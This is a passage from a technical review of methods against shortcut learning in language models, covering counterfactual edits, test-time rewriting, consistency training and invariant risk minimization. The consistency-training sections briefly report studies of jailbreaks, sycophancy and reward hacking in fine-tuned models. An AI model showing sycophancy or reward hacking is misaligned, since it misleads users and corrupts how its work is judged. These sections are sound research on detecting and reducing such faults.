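| Linear SVM | Unedited | −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT | Edited | −18.4 | −31.4 |
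| BERT | Unedited | −16.1 | −13.6 |

Noise in the edited words did at least about twice as much damage on Yelp as on IMDb, as the reasoning predicts. Noise in the unedited words slightly improved the linear model on Yelp, but not BERT. The results did not follow the predicted pattern when the words were selected using attention weights or gradients rather than by people. The edited words therefore seem to contain evidence that remains useful on new data, but the test can't show that they contain all such evidence.

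The inference results show the same pattern but are harder to interpret. BERT lost 22 to 25 points on MNLI when random words replaced the marked words, and about 5 when random words replaced the unmarked ones. The researchers used only pairs with at least ten marked words, and many of these had more marked words than unmarked ones, so the larger loss is partly due to more of the text being replaced.

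### When ordinary examples work as well

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested whether training on edited pairs helps a model on inference data from another source. They trained RoBERTa on 1,700 original SNLI pairs, on those pairs plus their edited versions (8,300 in total), or on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. They then tested it on MNLI, which draws its premises from ten kinds of text. Adding the edits to the originals helped, but the median score was no better than with 8,300 ordinary pairs.

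Edited copies repeat most of the original wording, so they add less variety. The data with edits contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary sample. Huang and colleagues also tested the models by appending "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, which adds a negation without changing the correct label. The model trained with edits did worse than both of the others, including one trained on a fifth as much data.

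An edit may still be worth buying if it costs less than a new example. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) studied this in *More Bang for Your Buck* using BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. Crowd workers changed up to four terms in a question to reverse its answer. The researchers paid $0.20 per edited question and estimated $0.60 for a new one. At those prices, one original question with three edits costs $1.20, the same as two new questions, so a budget that buys 1,500 new questions would buy 3,000 questions in such groups of four.

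At that price, RoBERTa did about 10% better on expert-written edits and 5% better on MultiRC questions. Edits still helped at r = 0.6. When edits cost as much as new questions, the two kinds of training data performed about equally on two of the three test sets, so much of the benefit came from getting more examples for the same budget.

For language inference, editing existing examples may not be faster than writing new ones. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (2020), annotators took 3–4 minutes per prompt with all five data collection methods, whether or not they started from an existing sentence. Edits in the SNLI pilot took about as long, at four minutes each. If edits save no time, the case for them depends on whether they teach the model something that ordinary examples do not.

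### Edits that cover only part of the evidence

Joshi and He attribute the mixed results to the features that editors leave unchanged. A contradiction can depend on a verb, a number or a negation. If editors always change the verb, the numbers stay the same while the labels change, so numbers look as irrelevant to the label as a shortcut does in the combined original and edited data.

The worked example shows the effect if the intended feature x₁ is split into two parts, one equal to 0.6y plus noise and the other equal to 0.8y plus noise, where the noise terms are independent and have variance 1. Because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, the two parts together are as informative as x₁. If editors reverse only the first part, the second part and the shortcut both have zero correlation with the label on average, so the model gives weight only to the first part. Its accuracy is Φ(0.6) = 72.6%.

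| Part of the evidence edited | Training distribution | Shortcut becomes noise | Shortcut reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| First part only | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Second part only | 78.8% | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| Both parts | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Editing only the weaker part makes the model perform worse than no editing if the shortcut becomes uncorrelated with the correct answer, but much better if the correlation reverses. Whether incomplete edits are worthwhile therefore depends on how badly the shortcut will fail.

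Each edit can change just one of the two parts, as long as the edits together cover both. If half the edits reverse the first part and half reverse the second, the model puts weight on both parts and a small negative weight on the shortcut. It then scores 83.3% when the shortcut becomes noise, nearly as well as when every edit changes both parts.

Joshi and He state the general result as a proposition. It assumes noise of variance 1, intended features whose squared means add up to 1, and shortcuts whose squared means also add up to 1. The test data has shortcuts that are pure noise. The error of a model is the average squared difference between its output and that of the ideal model, which uses only the intended features. Let s be the sum of the squared means of the edited features. According to the proposition, incomplete edits give a larger error than no edits whenever

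s < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.767.

The threshold appears too high because the proof treats the edited and unedited parts of the intended evidence as uncorrelated in the test data, although both follow the label. Restoring the missing term gives an error of (1 − s)/(2(1 + s)) with incomplete edits. The error without edits is 1/6, so the corrected threshold is s = 0.5. The table is consistent with this lower threshold. Editing only the second part gives s = 0.64, which is below the original threshold of 0.767, yet accuracy rises from 76.0% to 78.8%. The qualitative conclusion still holds. In this model, edits must cover at least half of the evidence to help against a shortcut that becomes noise.

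### Transfer from one kind of edit to another

Joshi and He sorted the human edits of SNLI by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type and compared it with a model trained on 1,400 unedited pairs. They measured accuracy on test edits of each type and averaged it over five runs.

| Training edits | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number or quantity | Negation | Words deleted |
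|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by about four points but lowered it on negations by 14. Training on phrase replacements transferred better, probably because they include many kinds of change. The negation test had only 80 examples, so the exact size of that drop is uncertain. With several different samples of SNLI, the gap was nine points.

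The harm also depends on how much of the training data consists of edits. When edits made up 10% of 7,000 training pairs, the model trained on insertions scored 77.3% on negations, the same as without edits, but its gain on insertions shrank to less than one point. On BoolQ, where 683 of the 9,427 training questions were edits, training on word replacements improved accuracy on all five types of edit in the test. Training on edits that added or removed a negation improved accuracy on negations by ten points but lowered it by two to three points on replaced words and phrases.

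In an experiment with the total fixed at 1,400 SNLI examples, accuracy on MNLI rose as the edits covered more types of change. Collecting more edits did not have the same effect. Data with edits worked better than ordinary SNLI data only below about 2,000 examples, presumably because the people writing the edits kept making similar changes, while each new ordinary example could bring a new kind of evidence.

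A stronger pretrained model may already use the evidence that edits are meant to teach it to use. BERT scored 59.7% on MNLI after training on ordinary SNLI pairs and 60.2% with edits, a difference within the variation between runs. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 73.8% without edits and 70.0% with them. Both models are small by current standards, so the benefits measured on BERT are a poor guide to what edits would do for a much larger model.

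Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call a model's neglect of unedited evidence "myopia". They suggest that edited data helps sentiment classification more than natural language inference because sentiment depends on fewer intended features, so the edits cover most of them. In one example, RoBERTa trained with edited reviews misclassified a positive review as negative, by a small margin, because it opened with "it's predictable, but". RoBERTa trained without them was 99% confident that the review was positive. Editors had mostly changed words, so the data did little to teach the model to use sentence structure.

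Their remedy adds two penalties. One favours features whose link to the label is the same in the original and the edited data. The other keeps the representations of an original and its edited copy close together in the parts that do not affect the prediction. Average accuracy on unfamiliar data rose by 1.0 to 5.9 points, but it is unclear whether the penalties recover the neglected evidence. In the worked example, the unedited part of x₁ and the shortcut both agree with the label in the originals and disagree with it in the copies, so a penalty that uses only these data cannot keep one and reject the other. It may still strike a useful compromise between them.

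### Edits that strengthen a shortcut

Editors can also strengthen a shortcut. Joshi and He found that hypotheses with a negation were more likely to be contradictions in the edited SNLI data than in the originals. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, training with the edits lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 55.7%. On the test that appends "and false is not true", accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6%, consistent with Huang and colleagues' result. The edits also strengthened the link between entailment and words shared by the premise and hypothesis.

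Negation probably became linked to contradiction because adding a negation is the easiest way to write a contradiction. When workers changed an entailed hypothesis into a contradictory one, "no" was among the ten words they inserted most often. Editing the premise avoids this problem because the same hypothesis then appears with several labels, so a negation in it doesn't predict the label. In *New Protocols and Negative Results*, having annotators edit premises largely removed the link between negation and contradiction, and no strong new link replaced it.

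### Edits written by language models

Early automatic methods produced poor edits. Kaushik and colleagues used four programs that rewrite positive text as negative or the reverse. A linear classifier trained with the programs' edits scored 62.9–74.3% on Amazon reviews. It scored 79.3% when trained with human edits and 74.5% when trained with the same number of original reviews.

Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022), in *CORE*, tried to make machine edits more varied by giving the model material from real text. Their method has three steps:

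1. A search model looks through about eight million sentences from reviews for ones that resemble the input but express the opposite opinion. It learned to do this from human edits, with paraphrases as examples of what not to retrieve.
2. A simple program extracts the content words from the retrieved sentences.
3. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, receives the input, these words, instructions like those given to the human editors and four worked examples. It then writes a minimal edit that uses some of the words.

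The researchers added 1,700 edits to the full IMDb training set and trained DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT.

| Edits added | Tweets | Short film reviews | Yelp | Human-edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | 84.6% | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| Written by people | 75.8% | 88.2% | 91.3% | 88.5% |
| GPT-3 without retrieved words | 75.9% | 88.4% | 92.3% | 86.2% |
| CORE | 78.1% | 90.8% | 92.0% | 86.4% |

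CORE did better than human edits on all three unfamiliar collections. On HANS, a language inference test with misleading word overlap, accuracy was 68.2% without edits. GPT-3's unaided edits lowered it to 64.4%, while CORE's edits, which draw on retrieved words, raised it to 72.6%. Without the retrieved words, GPT-3 relied on simple changes such as negation, which it used in about 1,400 edits, compared with about 700 of CORE's.

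These gains are surprising because many of the labels were wrong. In samples of 100 edits, Dixit and colleagues found errors in 41% for film reviews and 40% for inference. They credit the variety of the edits, but another reason may be that an edit with the wrong label can still help remove the shortcut's correlation. If 41% of the edits in the two-feature model leave the input unchanged but reverse its label, the shortcut still appears equally often with both labels, so its correlation disappears as it does with perfect edits. The weight on x₁ falls from 0.50 to 0.31 and the shortcut receives a small negative weight, but accuracy when the shortcut becomes noise is 83.6%, almost as high as with perfect edits. A failed edit would do more damage if it changed the shortcut, for example by turning a horror film into a romance.

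Minimal edits may also be too restrictive. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, let a language model make larger changes while keeping the text similar to the original document. In some settings, sentiment classifiers trained with these edits outperformed those trained with human edits.

Language models can also make the reverse edit, changing the shortcut and keeping the label. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) used restaurant reviews in which mentioning the food was correlated with the rating. A language model rewrote each review to mention food more or less, guided by reviews with similar ratings. On reviews where the correlation had changed, the edits raised accuracy from 64% to 75%. Simply asking the model to write more examples lowered accuracy to 62%, so the gain came from what the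 edits changed, not from extra machine-written text.

The error rates in *CORE* come from a model that is now far out of date. GPT-4o made far fewer label errors in the UNMASK audit described earlier, but those edits were meant to leave the answer unchanged, and a second model had already filtered them. Correct labels also don't guarantee variety, since a better model could write a thousand valid contradictions that all depend on negation.

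### Checking edited data before training on it

Anyone who collects edits, from people or from a model, can test for the faults described above.

1. **Labels.** Ask people who do not know the intended label to judge each edited input. Khashabi and colleagues had annotators judge each question without its original beside it, because some edits make sense only next to the text they came from. With a sample of 100 edits and an error rate near 40%, the estimate is uncertain by about ten points either way.
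2. **Variety.** Sort the edits by type, leave one type out of training and test on it, with a model trained on the same number of unedited examples for comparison. Keeping the work of several editors may help. On the IMDb reviews, the changes by two editors of the same review overlapped by only 25.5%, but the researchers kept just one version.
3. **New shortcuts.** Compare how strongly common words predict the label before and after adding the edits. For tasks with two inputs, also train a model on one input alone. With 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, a model that saw only the hypothesis reached 60.2%. With edits included it reached 44.0%, compared with 34.7% for always choosing the most common label.
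4. **Traces of editing.** Train a classifier to distinguish edited inputs from originals. BERT did this with 77.3% accuracy on the film reviews. A model that recognises the copies could keep using a shortcut on the originals and reverse it on the copies, so it would fit all the training labels without giving up the shortcut.
5. **Cost.** Spend the same annotation time on ordinary examples and compare the results on data from another source. Use the pretrained model intended for deployment, since edits that help a weaker model may add nothing to a stronger one.

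## Editing inputs so that the correct answer stays the same

The edits in counterfactually augmented data (CAD) change the intended evidence and leave the shortcut alone. An editor can also do the reverse and change only the shortcut, so that the correct answer stays the same. Veitch and colleagues define the property that such edits should teach. Let x(z) be the version of an input that would have existed if the shortcut had taken the value z. A model f has *counterfactual invariance* to the shortcut if

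f(x(z)) = f(x(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′.

For example, a sentiment classifier should give the same output when someone changes the gender of a sentence's subject.

In the two-feature example, suppose an editor copies each training example and, in the copy, changes x₂ from y plus noise to −y plus the same noise while keeping the label y. Over the originals and copies together, the average product of x₂ with both the label and x₁ is 0. The best weights are 1/2 on the intended feature and 0 on the shortcut, the same as when the editor reverses x₁ and the label.

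An editor who keeps the answer the same must know the shortcut and change it fully, which an editor who changes the answer doesn't have to do. But they only have to leave the intended evidence alone, rather than cover all of it. If the edit turns x₂ into pure noise instead of reversing it, the weights are 0.45 on the intended feature and 0.18 on the shortcut. Partial edits can still help. In simulations by Feder and colleagues, edits that moved the shortcut only about a fifth of the intended distance did better than methods without edits, even when the shortcut strongly predicted the label.

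Training on edits that keep the correct answer the same makes a model less sensitive to features that should not matter, while training on edits that change the answer makes it more sensitive to features that should. A model that gives every input the same output has perfect counterfactual invariance, so a low flip rate on answer-preserving edits is a good sign only if the model still responds when the intended evidence changes.

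### Penalties that match the causal direction

Producing every version x(z) of every training example is often impractical. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out what counterfactual invariance implies for ordinary, unedited data. An invariant model's outputs must be statistically independent of the shortcut, either across all examples or among examples with the same label. A training penalty can encourage this independence if someone has recorded the shortcut's value on each example. Which kind of independence to require depends on the causal structure:

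| Causal direction | Source of the link between shortcut and label | Outputs should be independent of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes input | Common cause or selection | Within each label |
| Input causes label | Common cause | Across all examples |
| Input causes label | Selection only | Within each label |

The last row also assumes that the shortcut has no bearing on the label apart from the selection.

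A small example shows the effect of the wrong choice. Suppose the label causes the input, x₁ is y plus noise as before, and the shortcut z is +1 if a certain word is present and −1 if it is absent. The shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time. A model that outputs x₁ ignores the word and is 84.1% accurate. Its average output is 0.8 on examples with the word and −0.8 on those without, because most examples with the word are positive and most without it are negative. A penalty across all examples raises the loss for this difference even though the model is invariant.

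The model can equalise the two averages by outputting x₁ − 0.8z. It then relies on the word in the opposite direction from the training data, and its accuracy falls to 61.8%. The penalty within each label would not have changed the original model, because among positive examples x₁ has the same distribution with and without the word.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose readers vote reviews helpful because of their content, and reviews are equally informative on average across websites, but one website has generous voters and reviews that open with a greeting. Among reviews voted helpful, those with a greeting will then be less informative on average, because generous voters also vote for less informative reviews. A model that scores informativeness correctly will give these reviews lower scores, and the penalty within each label will raise its loss for doing so.

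In experiments with text classifiers, Veitch and colleagues also found that a mismatched penalty lowered accuracy and made models more sensitive to the shortcut. Even the right penalty does not guarantee invariance, because changing the shortcut might raise the output on some inputs and lower it on others, and these changes can cancel out in the distribution that the penalty measures.

### Rewriting the input when the model is used

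Edits can also help after training. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) leave the trained model as it is and edit each new input:

1. A second model rewrites the input once for each value of the shortcut and changes nothing else.
2. The trained model makes a prediction for each version.
3. A weighted average of these predictions becomes the answer.

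The shortcut value in the original input no longer affects the answer, as long as it does not affect the weights.

The analysis assumes that the label causes the input, that the intended content and the shortcut are independent among examples with the same label, and that the model's probabilities match its training data. A probability p has log-odds log(p/(1 − p)). For a version with shortcut value s, Bayes' rule then gives

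log-odds of the model's prediction = log-odds from the intended content + λ(s)
λ(s) = log [P(s | y = 1) / P(s | y = 0)]

The shortcut therefore shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every input.

One of the paper's two tasks is to tell from a short biography whether someone is a paralegal (y = 1) or an attorney (y = 0). In the training data, 95% of the paralegals were women and 95% of the attorneys were men. The shift λ is therefore log 19 = 2.94 for a woman and −2.94 for a man. If a biography's content makes "paralegal" 80% likely, or 4 to 1, the odds of "paralegal" become 76 to 1 (98.7%) in the version about a woman and 4 to 19 (17.4%) in the version about a man.

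| Probability of "paralegal" from content alone | Version about a woman | Version about a man | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 96.6% | 7.3% | 52.0% |
| 80% | 98.7% | 17.4% | 58.0% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 50.0% | 74.9% |

The equal-weight averages are in the right order, as they would be with any fixed weights, because stronger content raises the prediction on every version. But they are poorly *calibrated*, meaning the probabilities do not match how often the label is correct. For example, biographies that get 58% would describe paralegals 80% of the time.

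The optimal weight on each version is the probability of its shortcut value in the training data, given the intended content. If the content is 80% likely to describe a paralegal, the probability that the person is a woman is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. The weighted average is 0.77 × 98.7% + 0.23 × 17.4% = 80%, which matches the probability based on the content alone.

These weights depend on the training data, which the user may not have. Matton and colleagues estimate them from the probability that the language model assigns to the text of each version. This works if the model has learned the distribution of its training texts and the rewrites differ only in the shortcut. If rewriting the text for one value of the shortcut produces clumsy sentences, the model will assign that version a low probability because of the clumsiness.

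An automatic procedure therefore chooses between estimated and equal weights, using only unlabelled inputs. It chooses the estimated weights only if the shortcut has a substantial effect, the weights are not concentrated at one value, and they vary with the content as the theory predicts.

### Results on two tasks and six models

The second task was to judge whether a solution to a maths problem was correct. The shortcut was a final sentence in which the user said that the solution was correct, that it was incorrect, or that they were unsure. Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six open models of 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on data in which this sentence strongly predicted the label, then tested them on data in which the relationship was reversed. They trained each model to predict either all the text or only the answer. The table gives the AUC, averaged over the six models.

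| Method | Maths, all text | Occupation, all text | Maths, answer only | Occupation, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.062 | 0.271 | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.913 | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Estimated weights | 0.745 | 0.930 | 0.654 | 0.814 |
| Automatic choice | 0.725 | 0.930 | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Fine-tuned on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.938 | 0.791 | 0.945 |

In three of the four columns, averaging over rewrites scored close to fine-tuning on balanced data, where the shortcut did not predict the label. The exception was maths with answer-only training, probably because the balanced models had learned more about maths. A model that can predict most labels from the user's opinion gains little in training from checking the solution. When the shortcut was weakened to appear with 75% of incorrect solutions instead of 95%, averaging with equal weights scored 0.796 and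 balanced training scored 0.790.

As the theory predicts, the estimated weights did badly after answer-only training, because that training does not teach the model how often each shortcut value accompanies each kind of text. On occupations with answer-only training, equal weights matched balanced training in AUC but were worse calibrated, also as predicted, with about twice the calibration error (0.151 compared with 0.078).

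Poor calibration can ruin the final decisions even when the ranking is useful. On maths with answer-only training, equal weights gave only 52.1% accuracy, compared with 71.5% for balanced training. The choice of sentences helps explain this, because "correct" and "unsure" were each 19 times as common with correct solutions as with incorrect ones in training. Two of the three versions therefore pushed the model towards "correct". By the formula above, a solution with a 20% chance of being correct would get an average of 56%. The "unsure" sentence strongly raised these models' predictions of correctness, even though its wording seems neutral.

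The method also helped models that had not been fine-tuned. Their AUC rose from 0.113 to 0.609 on the maths test and from 0.762 to 0.792 on occupations. But removing a shortcut lowers performance when the shortcut still predicts the label. On maths tests where it predicted the label as it had in training, the fine-tuned models scored 0.96 without edits and about 0.7 with them.

### Training a model to agree with itself

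Averaging requires several predictions for every input. *Consistency training* instead trains a language model to respond alike to different versions of a prompt, without needing the correct answer. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first answers a clean prompt x₀. Training then makes the same answer y more likely on versions that contain a misleading cue. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) gives the loss as

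loss = −Σ log p(y | x)

where the sum runs over all versions except x₀.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) used this approach against sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse). It compared BCT with activation consistency training (ACT), which matches the model's internal activations instead of its answers. BCT protected better against jailbreaks, while ACT hardly affected how often the model refused harmless requests.

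The choice of reference prompt matters. If a developer applied BCT to the biography classifier with the version about a woman as the reference, the model would learn to answer "paralegal" 98.7% of the time on both versions. Gender would no longer affect its answers, but it would call most attorneys paralegals. A reference prompt without the shortcut is better only if the model answers that prompt well.

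In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) used four kinds of consistency training to teach two small models to ignore hints such as "I believe the answer is B". Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Invariance to a hint means ignoring it whether or not it is correct, so a developer who wants the model to use good hints and reject bad ones needs a different training signal. More worryingly, the effect was usually much smaller when the hint came after the answer options rather than before them, where it had been in training.

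### Why agreement can preserve a shortcut

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to have a known fault, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. One fault was predicting a restaurant review's sentiment from whether it mentioned the ambiance. To teach this shortcut, they kept only positive reviews that mentioned ambiance and negative reviews that did not, and trained the models to predict sentiment on 2,019 of these. They measured how often the models followed the shortcut on 4,279 reviews that broke the pattern.

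Consistency training reduced this measure in 86 of 173 runs, about what chance would produce. Of the two methods that use paired prompts, BCT lowered it by 13.2 percentage points on average and improved 14 of 20 runs, while ACT raised it by 9.5 points and improved 6 of 20. Neither count differs significantly from chance. The other five methods also ran on two 70-billion-parameter models, where 9 of 10 runs improved, by 25.5 points on average. That result is promising but comes from a single random seed.

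Some of BCT's apparent improvement may reflect damage to the models, because a model that can no longer do the task will also follow the shortcut less often. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing gives 25%, models averaged 25.7% after BCT and 28.2% after ACT, compared with about 52% after the other methods. The size of the damage is uncertain because the paper's MMLU scores for individual base models do not match these averages.

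The other five methods train a model on its own answers. One takes the most confident of three answers to the same prompt. Another keeps a plain answer only if it agrees with a step-by-step answer or one in a structured format. In both methods, the answers are all about the same review, so if it mentions ambiance, they can all rely on that word and still agree.

In the two-feature model, two versions of an input with the same x₁ and x₂ get the same output whatever the weights, so a consistency loss is zero even for a model that uses only the shortcut. The loss can penalize reliance on a shortcut only if the shortcut differs between the versions.

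Consistency training made sycophancy worse in most runs and reduced it in only 43 of 174. Africa and Mani note that their models were already sycophantic, so the answers the models generated as training targets were often sycophantic too. Earlier work started from models that usually answered clean prompts well. Consistency training reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, in 63% of runs. But training on a single answer per prompt, with no check for agreement, reduced it in 70%, so agreement was probably not the main cause of the improvement.

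### When these edits are possible

All these methods except the generic kinds of consistency training require knowing the shortcut in advance. Someone must also decide that the shortcut is irrelevant. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent, points out that much of the models' usefulness comes from inferring facts about the user and adapting to them. Invariance to a user's background is therefore right for only some prompts.

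Many features matter somewhat, but some methods sort them into relevant and spurious. Kumar and colleagues warn that these methods impose the wrong invariance whenever they misclassify a feature. They instead penalise the squared difference between a feature's effect on the model's output and its estimated effect on the correct label. If removing an insult lowers a comment's chance of being toxic by 30 percentage points, the penalty pushes the model towards a 30-point change rather than no change. For a simple linear model, they prove that the estimates only have to rank the features correctly. However, the penalty uses one average effect for each feature, and an insult may matter much more in one comment than in another.

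An editor must also be able to change the shortcut. Matton and colleagues could swap the opinion sentences by a simple rule, but changing gender in a biography meant finding every pronoun, title, first name and email address that revealed it. A language model made these edits and a second model checked them. The test set included only paralegals whose biographies the editing model could write in male, female and neutral versions, so the results do not cover biographies where the edit failed. Nobody can write editing instructions for a shortcut that people cannot see, such as the features that reveal a patient's sex on a chest X-ray.

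Finally, the editor must separate the shortcut from the intended evidence. Feder and colleagues wanted to diagnose patients from hospital notes without relying on the writing style of the doctor or nurse. Suppose one doctor mostly treats patients with high blood pressure and always records the reading. A language model rewriting another patient's note in this doctor's style may treat the readings as part of it and add an invented one. The edit would then change the medical evidence but not the label, which would teach the classifier to ignore that evidence.

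To solve this, they matched patients with similar medications and laboratory results. To estimate what another doctor would have written in a patient's discharge summary, they took a matched patient whose summary that doctor had written. Using the classifier's numerical representation of the notes, they calculated the difference between the matched patient's summary and earlier progress note, then added it to the first patient's earlier note. This assumes that changing the author affects similar patients' notes in the same way.

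The method raised precision in identifying medical conditions by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8, compared with ordinary training, on notes from hospitals outside the training data. Generating more examples with a language model, without matching patients, helped less than any of the methods designed for new hospitals.

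## Training across several environments

The edits in the previous section require someone to know the shortcut, but data from several sources can sometimes replace that knowledge. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues imagine photographs of cows from two countries. In one country 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in the other 90% do. Grass predicts "cow" better in one country than in the other, while the animal's shape predicts it equally well in both. Comparing the countries can therefore reveal that grass is unreliable, even if nobody suspected it.

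Each country's photographs form one environment. Ordinary training pools the environments, so it loses the comparison between them. The handwritten digits in MNIST, for example, came from different writers working under different conditions. The data set mixes the writers so that its training and test sets are alike, which discards the information about what stays the same from one writer to the next.

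### One classifier for every environment

*Invariant risk minimisation (IRM)* treats a model as two parts. The first part, Φ, turns an input into features, and the second, w, is a classifier that turns those features into a prediction. If Rₑ is the average error in environment e, IRM solves

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w
such that, in every environment e, no other classifier w′ gives a lower Rₑ(w′∘Φ).

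If Φ passes on the colour of the background, the best classifier for the second country gives grass more weight than the best classifier for the first. No single w is then best for both countries, so this Φ breaks the condition. For the usual loss functions, the condition requires inputs with the same features to have the same average label in every environment.

Two simpler approaches would not work. One is to look for features that have the same distribution everywhere, but that would reject the cow's shape if one country's photographs contained more cows. The other is to minimise the error in whichever environment is worst. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to ordinary training with different weights on the environments, so a shortcut that helps in all of them survives. (The group methods in the next section avoid this by separating out the examples on which the shortcut fails.)

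### From the condition to a gradient penalty

The IRM problem has two levels because checking the condition for a single Φ requires finding the best classifier in each environment. Doing this at every training step is too slow, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty.

They first considered penalising the distance between w and the best classifier in each environment. This fails when Φ has shrunk the shortcut almost to nothing, because the best classifier then compensates by putting a very large weight on it. The distance therefore grows as Φ approaches the desired solution, and drops to zero only when the shortcut is completely gone. They instead used the slope of the error with respect to w, which changes smoothly and is zero when w is the best classifier.

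They also had to stop training from shrinking Φ and enlarging w by the same factor, which reduces the penalty without changing any prediction. They did this by fixing w at the number 1, so that Φ becomes the whole model. The resulting loss, IRMv1, is

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

The penalty is zero if multiplying all of the model's outputs by a constant would not reduce the error in any environment. It is positive if, for example, the outputs are too confident in one environment and not confident enough in another.

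### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on digits coloured red or green. The label was 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, but they reversed a random quarter of the labels, so even a model that recognises every digit is right only 75% of the time. Colour agreed with the label on 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but on only 10% in the test environment.

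| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRMv1 came within about six points of a model that received no colour information. But Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for IRMv1 by trying random ones and keeping those with the best minimum accuracy over all three environments, including the test environment. Settings can't be chosen this way without data in which the colours are reversed.

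### The two-feature example in two environments

The two-feature example from the first section shows what the penalty detects and what it misses. The intended feature x₁ is y plus noise in both environments, A and B. The shortcut x₂ is m·y plus noise, where m, the shortcut's strength, is 1 in A and 0.5 in B.

For a model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and squared error, the best constant by which to multiply the output in an environment is the average of output × label divided by the average of output²:

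(w₁ + m w₂) / [(w₁ + m w₂)² + w₁² + w₂²]

A model that uses only x₁, with weights (1, 0), has a best multiplier of 1/2 in both environments. With weights (1, 1), the best multiplier is 2/6 = 1/3 in A and 1.5/4.25 = 6/17 in B. Because these differ, rescaling this model cannot remove the penalty.

| Weights on x₁ and x₂ | Best multiplier in A | Best multiplier in B | Total squared error | Accuracy, shortcut reversed |
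|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.28), ordinary training | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.79 | 59.5% |
| (1, 1) | 0.333 | 0.353 | 0.80 | 50.0% |
| (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 84.1% |
| (1, 3) | 0.154 | 0.154 | 1.00 | 26.4% |

The total error is the sum of the errors in both environments after the best common rescaling. Ordinary training produces the model with the lowest total error, 0.21 below that of the best model using only x₁. This model's multipliers are nearly equal, so its penalty, the sum of the squared slopes, is only 0.0017. IRMv1 therefore ranks the intended model above the ordinarily trained one only if λ is more than about 120.

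The last row shows a more serious problem. A model with weights (1, 3) relies mainly on the shortcut, but its best multiplier is 2/13 in both environments (4/26 in A and 2.5/16.25 in B), so it incurs no penalty. It also has the same total error as the intended model and the same average accuracy over the two environments, 84.1%. But if the shortcut reverses, its accuracy drops to 26.4%, far below that of a model from ordinary training.

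The tie depends on the strength of the intended feature. If x₁ were 0.8y plus noise instead of y plus noise, the model using only x₁ would have a total error of 1.22, while two models that use the shortcut would incur no penalty and have an error of 1.00. IRM would then produce one of these two models, even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser.

A third environment exposes the flaw in the (1, 3) model. If x₂ is pure noise there, the best multiplier is 1/11 rather than 2/13. Any strength m other than 1 or 0.5 would also change the multiplier, because setting the formula equal to 2/13 gives a quadratic equation in m with only those two solutions. The same reasoning applies to every model that uses x₂, because a quadratic equation has at most two solutions.

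### How many environments are enough

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models with squared error, d − r + d/r sufficiently different training environments are enough for invariance in training to carry over to all environments. Here d is the number of input dimensions and r is the number that Φ keeps. The formula gives 3 for d = 2 and r = 1, the same number as in the example, and 1,090 for d = 1,000 and r = 10. The researchers call the result pessimistic and note that two environments were often enough in their experiments.

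For classification, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a sharper condition that counts only the shortcut dimensions. In their linear model, IRM recovers the intended features if there are more environments than shortcut dimensions. Otherwise, some model that uses shortcuts satisfies IRM's invariance constraint and has a lower error than the intended model.

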